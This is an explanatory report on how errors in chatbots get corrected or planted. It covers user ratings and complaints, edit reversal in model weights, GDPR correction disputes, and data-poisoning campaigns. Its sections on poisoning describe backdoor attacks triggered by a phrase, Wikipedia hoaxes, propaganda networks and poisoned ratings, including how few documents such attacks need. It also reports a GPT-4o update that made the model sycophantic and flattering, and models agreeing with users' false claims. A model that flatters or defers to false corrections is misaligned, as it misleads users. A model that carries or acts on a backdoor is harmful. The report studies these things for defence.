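It is less clear how much of the problem comes from gaps in crowd-made records. *ListQA* and *TiEBe* both take their questions from Wikipedia, so the models missed facts that were already in a crowd-made source. Those errors can't be explained by facts missing from Wikipedia, but they might be explained by thin coverage, since a model has less to learn from a fact on one short page than from one repeated on hundreds. The tests also can't include events that Wikipedia leaves out, so they may understate the gap for the countries it covers worst.

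Poorer countries also have fewer news sites, books and digitised official documents, and a shortage of any of these could produce the same pattern. A direct test would add articles about randomly chosen neglected places, train one model with them and another without, and compare the two. None of these studies did that. There is good evidence that models are less accurate about poorer countries, but not that volunteers could close the gap by filling in Wikipedia or the map.

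### Seeing and undoing a correction

On the map, a neighbour can use a street's edit history to revert one wrong name without changing any others. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) describes a system meant to make AI-written updates to a text, such as a Wikipedia article, just as easy to inspect. The system proposes changes and lists which claims they would affect, so a reviewer can judge the claims without comparing two versions of the whole article.

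A model's weights have no edit history. When someone asks the model where a library is, the answer doesn't show whether it comes from an old web page, a recent one or a deliberate edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) treats finding an edited fact from the weights alone as a research problem, and removing that fact without damaging others is another.

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo chosen edits without the original model or a full list of what had changed. An earlier approach removes the strongest patterns in the edited matrix, where much of the edited information tends to lie. In one test on GPT-2, this left only 21% of the model's answers about the other edited facts unchanged. Jiang and colleagues weakened only parts of those patterns, which left 74% unchanged. Editing the chosen facts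 again left 85% unchanged.

Asking a model questions is also a poor way to check that it has lost a fact. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that they had taught a model by repetition and that it could no longer answer any questions about. Learning such a fact had raised the probability the model gave to a sentence stating it, and typically 69% of that increase remained. A wrong fact that seems to have disappeared could therefore still have some influence on the weights.

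A developer who has kept the original weights can restore them, but that also removes every good correction made since. A log of edits would allow something closer to a revert. In the method by Liu and colleagues, the change to the weights depends on two running totals, and each edit adds its own terms to both. In principle, the developer could subtract one edit's terms and recalculate the weights as if that edit had never happened. This would work only for facts added as logged edits, and most of the facts in a model come from training. The neighbour would also have to rely on the developer, because only the developer would have the log and be able to use it.

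## Correcting a chatbot directly

A resident who gets the library's old address from a chatbot can also raise the error with the chatbot's company by rating the answer, reporting the error, or typing the correction into the conversation.

A rating carries the least information. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has trained ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When it tries out a new version on a small number of users, it also looks at their combined ratings and at how they use the model.

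An error report explains what is wrong and goes to the company outside the conversation. OpenAI has a form for requesting the removal of personal data, though The Decoder expects it to limit the damage rather than solve the problem (*OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*). How to dispute an answer seems to have been unclear. Canadian privacy regulators published the results of a joint investigation in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (2026), and Dataconomy reports that OpenAI intends to clarify within six months how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers.

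A typed correction often includes the right answer, which the model can use for the rest of the conversation. The correction may also reach later models, because ChatGPT feeds user data back into training by default, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb. People may read it too. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI pays contractors to do so. But the user may have been wrong, and including a conversation in the training data doesn't mean anyone has checked the correction.

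### How ratings change a model

In the training process OpenAI outlines, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores them with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, so they can score answers nobody has rated.

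Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise learn odd answers that happen to score well. If an answer $y$ had probability $p(y)$ before tuning and gets a score of $r(y)$, the best compromise between the two aims is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger value means less change.

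Suppose a chatbot gives the library's new address 20% of the time and the old one 80%. One rater in ten knows the address and approves only of the right answer. The others can't tell and approve of either answer 80% of the time. The right answer then gets 82% approval and the wrong one 72%. With these approval rates as the scores and $\beta$ at 0.1, tuning raises the right answer's probability from 20% to about 40%.

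Now suppose the model gives the old address in a friendlier tone, and 90% of the people who can't tell which address is right approve of it. Approval of the old address rises to 81%, and the right answer ends up at about 22%. The small difference in tone cancels nearly all the benefit from the raters who knew the address.

If the chatbot never answers "Jubilee Road", the probability of that answer starts at zero and stays there no matter how many people press thumbs-down. Ratings can only shift a model between answers it already gives, so a fact missing from its training has to come from another source.

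### How many complaints are justified

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and users flag 60% of the wrong answers and 3% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong and users flag 120 of them. They also flag 294 of the 9,800 right answers. Only 120 of the 414 flags, or about 29%, are justified, because right answers vastly outnumber wrong ones. False alarms overwhelm vandalism detectors for the same reason.

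Assuming that users flag 60% of wrong answers is generous for questions like the library's address, since the people who ask usually don't know the answer. If they flagged only 10%, about 6% of flags would be justified. On a subject where the model gets 30% of answers wrong, about 90% of flags would be justified at the original flagging rates. A developer with limited staff should therefore start with complaints about subjects on which the model is already known to be weak.

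Repeated complaints are also much more reliable than single ones. If two people independently judge the same answer, both will flag about 72 of the 200 wrong answers but only about nine of the 9,800 right ones, so 89% of the double flags are justified. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so the developer first has to work out which complaints concern the same fact. People's judgments also aren't independent if they remember the same old street name.

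Developers can also look at who is complaining. Meta tried this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the American public in August 2022, partly to collect feedback. Its researchers wanted to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls, so they compared filters that judged each message separately with filters that considered everything a user had sent. The second kind generally worked better, because trolls tend to misbehave more than once. The chatbot is now out of date, and the researchers focused mainly on offensive language. Their method would catch few honest mistakes, since a polite user who believes that the library is still on Station Road does not behave like a troll.

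### Whether corrections help a model repair its answer

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests what a model can do with a justified complaint. It starts with 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Another model then made four flawed versions of each answer, giving 2,000 answers with a known error. In each version, it swapped a cause with its effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name or number with a similar one, or reversed a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database became an instruction to delete every account.

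The same model wrote three complaints about each error. One explained how to fix it, another only described the problem, and the vaguest just stated that the answer was wrong. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a complaint. The larger was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the smaller was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the error:

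| Complaint | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The vaguest complaint, which is roughly equivalent to a thumbs-down, gave both models only about a third of the benefit of a full correction. The results for the vaguer complaints come from a smaller test of 400 damaged answers, but the types of feedback ranked in the same order for both models. A chatbot that asks for the right answer after a thumbs-down should therefore get more useful feedback than one that offers only a button.

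Don-Yehiya and colleagues also collected complaints from real conversations in English. Many of these weren't corrections. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong. The researchers had a model discard complaints that would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, and the model kept 47.9% of the complaints. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

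In 1,000 of the remaining cases, showing the models the complaint again raised the larger model's repair rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

The figures for real conversations are less certain, because nobody had established the right answers. The judge decided whether a revision had done what the user asked, so it could credit a model with a repair for adopting the user's mistake. It also used the user's complaint as its standard, which gave an advantage to revisions written with that complaint. When people graded a sample of the same revisions, they agreed only weakly with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers, so those answers are better evidence that complaints help. But every complaint about them was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how the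 models would have handled a false one.

### Why AI judges overlook the repair

Before developers train a model on revised answers, they need to know which revisions are better. People are slow to judge this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a small comparison with human graders very difficult because the answers were long and the subjects varied. Developers often have another AI model judge the revisions instead.

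The researchers tested such a judge on cases where the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. A reliable judge should always prefer the first. These are the shares of cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did:

| | Revisions by the larger model | Revisions by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers | 54.6% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | 34% | 54% |

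In the other cases, the judge either preferred the answer that still had the problem or called a tie. The results for real conversations again depend on the uncertain grading, but the judge also missed many repairs to the damaged answers.

The judge could recognise the errors in a simpler comparison. Given an original o3 answer and the damaged version, which differed little apart from the error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Two complete revisions differ in many other ways, and the researchers found that the judge favoured improvements in style. Revisions written with a complaint contained more substantive changes.

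A model also seems to be worse at judging corrections it could not have made without help. When Gemini 3 Flash compared the smaller model's revisions, it chose the right one 87.7% of the time for errors it had been able to fix unaided, but only 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only after being given a complaint. This is a serious weakness for crowd correction, because a resident's report is most valuable when the model lacks the fact. An AI judge that would itself place the library on Station Road may mark down an answer just corrected to Jubilee Road.

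### The case that user feedback is mostly noise

An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), was much less encouraging. It examined two large collections of real chats. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that, late in long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained some kind of feedback, mostly negative. But on the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

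Praise could be misleading too. Some users praised a model for agreeing to a harmful request, so training it to repeat praised answers would have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. The simplest method pushed a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones. It lowered the Vicuna model's score on a test of difficult requests from 26.0 to 21.3 using one collection and to 24.3 using the other. They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticised answers to address the complaints, and trained Vicuna on the results. This raised its score on 80 easier questions from 6.09 to 6.68 or 6.86, depending on the collection, but lowered its score on the difficult requests from 26.0 to 24.5 or 23.4. Training on fresh GPT-4o-mini answers to randomly chosen prompts raised the score on the difficult requests to almost 29.

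Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the AI judges for such disappointing results. That may be true, since Liu and colleagues used AI models to score both the rewritten answers and the trained models. But the studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded more than half of theirs as personal preferences, while Liu and colleagues did not filter theirs this way. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

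Most likely, specific complaints about real errors are useful but hard to find among all the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not retrain a model. They expect the benefits to carry over to training, but this is untested.

### Agreeing with users who are wrong

In Jeripity Venkata's tests, leading models usually followed a false sentence. Training on ratings can make a model even more likely to agree with a mistaken user.

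In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

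The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had made several changes to the model at once, including to its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell from this account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

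Testing failed to stop the release partly because it relied on the same preferences, and a trial that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to reveal that it agrees with them too much. Users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

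The episode mainly concerned personal advice and emotional support, so it is only indirect evidence about factual errors. OpenAI did not report how often the update led ChatGPT to accept a false date or address. Still, a resident who reports a wrong street name with the thumbs-down button produces the same kind of data that OpenAI believes contributed to the problem.

### Disagreement that users don't notice

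Even a model that disagrees with a mistaken user may not change the user's mind. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers gave seven models false statements, taken from a set of exam questions, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Sometimes they asked directly whether a statement was true. In other prompts, a student asked for search terms or a professor asked for academic papers about the statement.

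The models objected to the statement in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors. They objected less often if the user had found the statement in a textbook than if a friend had mentioned it. In 29.4% of replies, the model combined an objection with praise or agreement, and most models tended to put the agreement first. A reply might call a false claim insightful and later call it an oversimplification.

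The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. They recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers and assigned each to one of four kinds of reply: an explicit refutation, an indirect objection, agreement followed by an indirect objection, or agreement alone. Each person read five replies and rated the accuracy of the false statement from 1 to 5 before and after each one. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers also asked for three search terms from every reply.

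Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably reduced belief in the false statements. Even then, fewer than half of the final ratings called the statement inaccurate:

| | After an indirect objection | After an explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German speakers | 28.6% | 43.8% |

Length may be part of the reason, since replies to these requests averaged nearly 47 lines and the objection usually took up only two or three of them. The Chinese results differed in that only agreement followed by an indirect objection had a significant effect, which the researchers had not expected. With three languages and four kinds of reply, the 12 groups averaged about 25 people each, so the difference between languages may not appear in a larger study.

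These participants were judging difficult academic claims that other people had made. A user who has just insisted that the library is on Station Road might read the reply more carefully, but might also be harder to persuade. Either way, a vague objection could leave the user believing that the chatbot has accepted the correction.

Starting a model's reply with "Wait a minute" made it object to more false statements and often reduced the praise, but it also led some models to object to true statements. A developer who started every reply this way might stop a chatbot from accepting bad corrections but also make it reject some good ones.

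### A legal right to correction

People whom a chatbot has described falsely may be able to do more than use a feedback button. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors about them corrected. A company can correct an ordinary database by changing the entry, but a model has no such entry, so European regulators now have to decide what the right means for models.

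In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but that would also have blocked accurate information about him.

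OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that a task force of European regulators found such measures helpful but not sufficient to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

The second complaint concerned a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output, adjust the model to stop such errors, and pay a fine.

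OpenAI replied that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. ChatGPT had since begun searching the web when people asked about individuals, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer, apparently because of these searches. But noyb argues that the false information may remain inside the model, and that Holmen cannot check whether it does. The original error is also hard to investigate, because The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation, not the whole conversation.

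Neither complaint has produced a known ruling. Both moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed the Austrian case as pending 19 months after filing, and noyb still listed the Norwegian case as pending after 20 months, in November 2026.

A complaint from the Netherlands did end in a settlement, although it concerned access to data, not a false statement. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explained that its training data was not indexed by person. It could search for something specific, such as an email address, but this would not find every passage about somebody. It found no copies of the complainant's address, and it agreed to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.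 Such a filter may keep a false statement out of the next model, but it doesn't supply the correct information.

The law may not cover every invented claim. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a false statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. If regulators decided that Holmen's supposed crimes were not personal data, he would have to rely on other laws, such as defamation law.

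German courts have acted faster under such laws, though for organisations rather than individuals. Campact, a campaigning association, went to the Hamburg Regional Court after the Grok account on X wrongly stated that the association received government money. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* dates the case to 23 September 2025. The court held Grok's operator, xAI, liable because it ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own. xAI had to prove the claim true, and Hogan Lovells notes that the company submitted nothing on that point.

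In Munich, two publishers sued Google because the AI summaries above its search results had linked them to scams. They had first formally demanded that Google stop, but it did not correct the summaries, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). The Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. Google said it would appeal.

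An order to stop making a statement is easier to enforce than an order to correct a model, because anyone can check the output. A company might comply by blocking the statement without changing the model's weights. These remedies also require that the error has harmed a person or an organisation. They would not help the resident of Jubilee Road, since a wrong street name for a library is not personal data and damages nobody's reputation.

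## Deliberate poisoning of records and feedback

Someone who wants an AI system to give a false answer can use the same routes as the resident of Jubilee Road. They can put the false claim into a record or web page that the system looks up, into text that developers collect for training, or into the ratings that companies use for preference tuning. Unlike vandals, who usually want people to see their work, someone who poisons a record may hope that nobody notices before a machine has copied it.

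### Two invented champions

Several chatbots have named Stoner, who blogs about computer security, as world champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!. The game is real, but Stoner made up the championship and added it to the game's Wikipedia article in early 2025. The article cited a website that Stoner had also written, so anyone who checked the citation would have found that it agreed with the article.

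The claim stayed on Wikipedia for about a year or longer, then disappeared within minutes after Stoner described the test in a blog post. The encyclopedia's usual protection had failed until then, presumably because few people read the article and hardly any of them would know who held such a title. Stoner doesn't report when the chatbots stopped repeating the claim. A developer who copied Wikipedia while the claim was up could also have trained a model on it.

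The other invented champion was Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. In February 2026 Germain published a ranking of technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke, while Anthropic's Claude did not treat it as real.

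Schneier's title refers to training data, but developers don't retrain chatbots overnight, so the chatbots must have found the ranking through retrieval. Retrieval can also pick up corrections quickly. By 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog had asked Grok the same question, and it described the ranking as a deliberate fake. Accurate news reports about the hoax were available for it to find by then. But Germain hadn't named Grok among the chatbots that were fooled, so its answer doesn't show when those chatbots stopped repeating the false ranking.

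Both demonstrations involved one person and a few questions, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. They also concerned subjects on which no true answer competed with the false one. A local library's address is closer to these cases than the name of a country's capital is, because only a few pages mention it. Both false claims came to light because their inventors confessed, which someone with a serious purpose would not do.

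Stoner recommends that AI systems check whether sources are independent instead of just counting them. This would have exposed the card-game title, but it can also block true claims. Suppose a system meets 1,000 new claims about obscure subjects. Ten are false, each with a single origin, and half of the 990 true ones have a second independent source. If the system requires two independent sources, it stops all ten false claims but also rejects 495 true ones. The new name of Jubilee Road might be among them, since the resident's edit could be the only source for weeks. A system could instead repeat the claim with a warning that all the support for it traces back to one source. This keeps the true claims available but relies on users to read the warning.

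### The Pravda network

Governments can do this on a much larger scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, and they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard argued that the network was trying to influence chatbots rather than human readers, as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had given a similar warning that February, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for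 large language model).

NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes this figure, arguing that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules, used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed up claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false.

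In their own test in April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions or to similarly narrow ones that the researchers had written to match Pravda stories. No answer to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

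Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search finds only poor sources. Their figures also give reason to doubt that Pravda caused most of the false answers. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four of the 21 answers used a Pravda link, so the chatbots must have got the claims in the other 17 elsewhere or made them up.

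The pattern is weaker evidence against grooming, because references confined to narrow questions fit both explanations. The researchers reasoned that a successful campaign would show up across all kinds of questions, but a campaign might target data voids because nothing there contradicts it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* itself accepts that people may create some data voids on purpose, and Lawfare argues that chatbots suffer from both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt them.

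Two studies from 2026 found higher rates. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions built from data voids. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers, many of which included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

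| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Similar claims, some of them widely debunked | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70%, often with a warning |

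The table doesn't show a trend, because the studies asked different questions and counted different things. The figures are highest where the researchers looked for subjects that reliable sources had ignored. GDI, for example, asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. No mainstream outlet had covered this because, according to GDI, it had not happened. News outlets rarely report that a village has not been captured, so a false report may be the only document a search finds.

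The largest study looked at ordinary election questions. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election in October 2026. They asked the same 54 questions in three languages over ten weeks, according to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026). These are the shares of answers that cited at least one source linked to a hostile state:

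| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Directly owned by one |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Pravda accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. Hostile-state sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't fully explain the citations. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified sources as state-owned.

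Evidence that propagandists try to influence chatbots is stronger than evidence that they succeed. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company, describe plans for Wikipedia-style websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The company built at least three such sites, but the hosting provider later blocked them, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation. On present evidence, the Pravda network has had a small direct effect on chatbots' answers, mostly on obscure subjects. Its indirect effect is harder to measure because other sites can repeat its stories. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that some Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda sites, which lends those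 sites Wikipedia's reputation.

One defence is to stop a chatbot's search tool from returning known propaganda sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34), perhaps because other pages carried the same claims. The test was too small to rule out a real effect. A list also needs constant updating, and whoever maintains it decides which outlets a chatbot's users can hear from.

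### False edits in copies of Wikipedia

False edits can also reach training data through copies of Wikipedia. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that Wikipedia doesn't let developers' software crawl the live site, and publishes copies at regular intervals instead. As with copies of OpenStreetMap, a false edit can therefore stay in a copy after the live article is corrected. The researchers estimated conservatively that somebody could get false edits into the copies of at least 6.5% of English articles if nobody took countermeasures, but they expected blocks and edit limits to prevent anything on that scale in practice. Many other language editions were more exposed than the English one, and training data for those languages often relies more heavily on Wikipedia. The researchers made no false edits, and they told Wikimedia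 about the weakness before publishing.

They suggest that Wikipedia hold back each copy for a while and apply any repairs that trusted editors make in the meantime. In their data on English Wikipedia, editors made half of their reverts within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day hold would therefore cut the bad edits left in a copy from 50% to 10%. The delay would matter very little for training, since a correction may already wait months for the next model, but it would matter more for a system that looks up today's news.

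These percentages cover only edits that someone eventually reverted, so they leave out false claims that no editor recognises. The card-game title would have passed through a hold of a day or even six months. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose quiet articles or languages with few moderators, where a short delay helps least. OpenStreetMap has the same problem in quiet places like Othello.

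### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the effect of false documents on a model's behaviour depended on their number rather than their share of the training text. A few false pages may therefore do harm even in a training set of billions.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. As is common practice, the larger models got proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into this text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

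Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the training text for the smallest and largest models, this was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\ \text{billion}} = 0.0035\%, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} = 0.00016\%$$

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. It would have needed about 5,400 to match the smallest model if the attack depended on the poisoned share of the training data. Adding ordinary text to a training set may therefore protect a model much less than developers would expect, and a larger collection also has more places where somebody could put false material.

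The result probably depends on what the other documents contain. Ordinary web pages don't include the secret phrase, so they don't teach the model to respond to it normally. The 6 Nimmt! title is similar, since no page names a different champion. A false address for the library would have to compete with years of pages that give the real one. In that case, 250 documents might be too few or far more than necessary. For facts like this, the number of true documents on the same subject may matter more than the size of the whole collection.

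Souly and colleagues did not test false facts, or whether the gibberish response would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a model learned to switch from English to German at a chosen phrase, and more training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior. Leading chatbots have far more than 13 billion weights, so applying the finding to them assumes that the pattern continues at larger sizes.

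More direct evidence about falsehoods comes from medicine. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. The experiment set the share of false text rather than the number of documents, so it supports the view that very little poison can matter but doesn't test the claim about document counts.

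### When the edits are true

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied a campaign that added only accurate information. Volunteers called Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 additions about animal welfare to more than 110 Wikipedia articles. One addition describes a restaurant company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens and the criticism of its slow progress. The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 general questions about the same companies, people and institutions, and ran three tests on small models.

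The best-controlled test used 36 of the additions, each paired with a section on another subject from the same article. For each question, the researchers ranked the passages by estimated influence, which they calculated by comparing how the passage and the question would each change a model's weights in training. Additions about animal welfare made up half of the passages. They filled 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare and about 50% for the general questions.

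Another test trained a model with about 1 billion weights on 118 of the edited articles and 118 unrelated ones, then estimated how its answers would change if any one document were left out of the training data. In each of five training runs, the ten documents that most influenced answers to animal-welfare questions all came from the campaign. For general questions, about five of the top ten came from it.

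The last test compared a model trained on the volunteers' additions with one trained on the unrelated articles. On text about animal welfare, the first had a perplexity of 8.4 and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model before any extra training. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

These effects are clear, but the last two are expected, since a model usually gets better at predicting text on any subject it has just been trained on. The volunteers' text also made up half of the training documents, but it is a tiny part of a leading model's training data. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect in leading models is only two to five times weaker, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and other websites repeat the same facts. They conclude that the edits "have already shaped" those models. However, they did not test any leading models, and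 they acknowledge that they measured how well models predict text, not what a chatbot tells people. If other websites do repeat the same facts, the change is also harder to attribute to Wikipedia.

Such a campaign is not poisoning as the term is used here, because the volunteers' additions are factual and have to meet Wikipedia's rules. Poisoning here means putting false information into a record. Intent to change what an AI system says would be a worse test, because it would also count the resident who corrects Station Road so that chatbots will give the right address. However, true statements can also mislead through selection. An article on a supermarket that devoted half its length to hens would give readers and models a distorted picture, even if every sentence had a good source.

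Openness helps with these borderline cases. When a campaign announces itself and edits under visible accounts, other editors can shorten a section that has grown out of proportion or add what it leaves out. They can't do this if a company pays for edits through accounts that seem unconnected. The volunteers name their group and purpose, so their editing is clearly advocacy. But a model's users get an answer shaped partly by whoever cared enough to edit, with nothing to tell them that a campaign was involved.

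### Poisoned ratings

Outsiders can influence a model's training through ratings, without publishing a web page. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could use prompts and ratings to teach a model a false fact. They tuned their main model, which had about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them from a simulated attacker. When the tuned model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it chose the false one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

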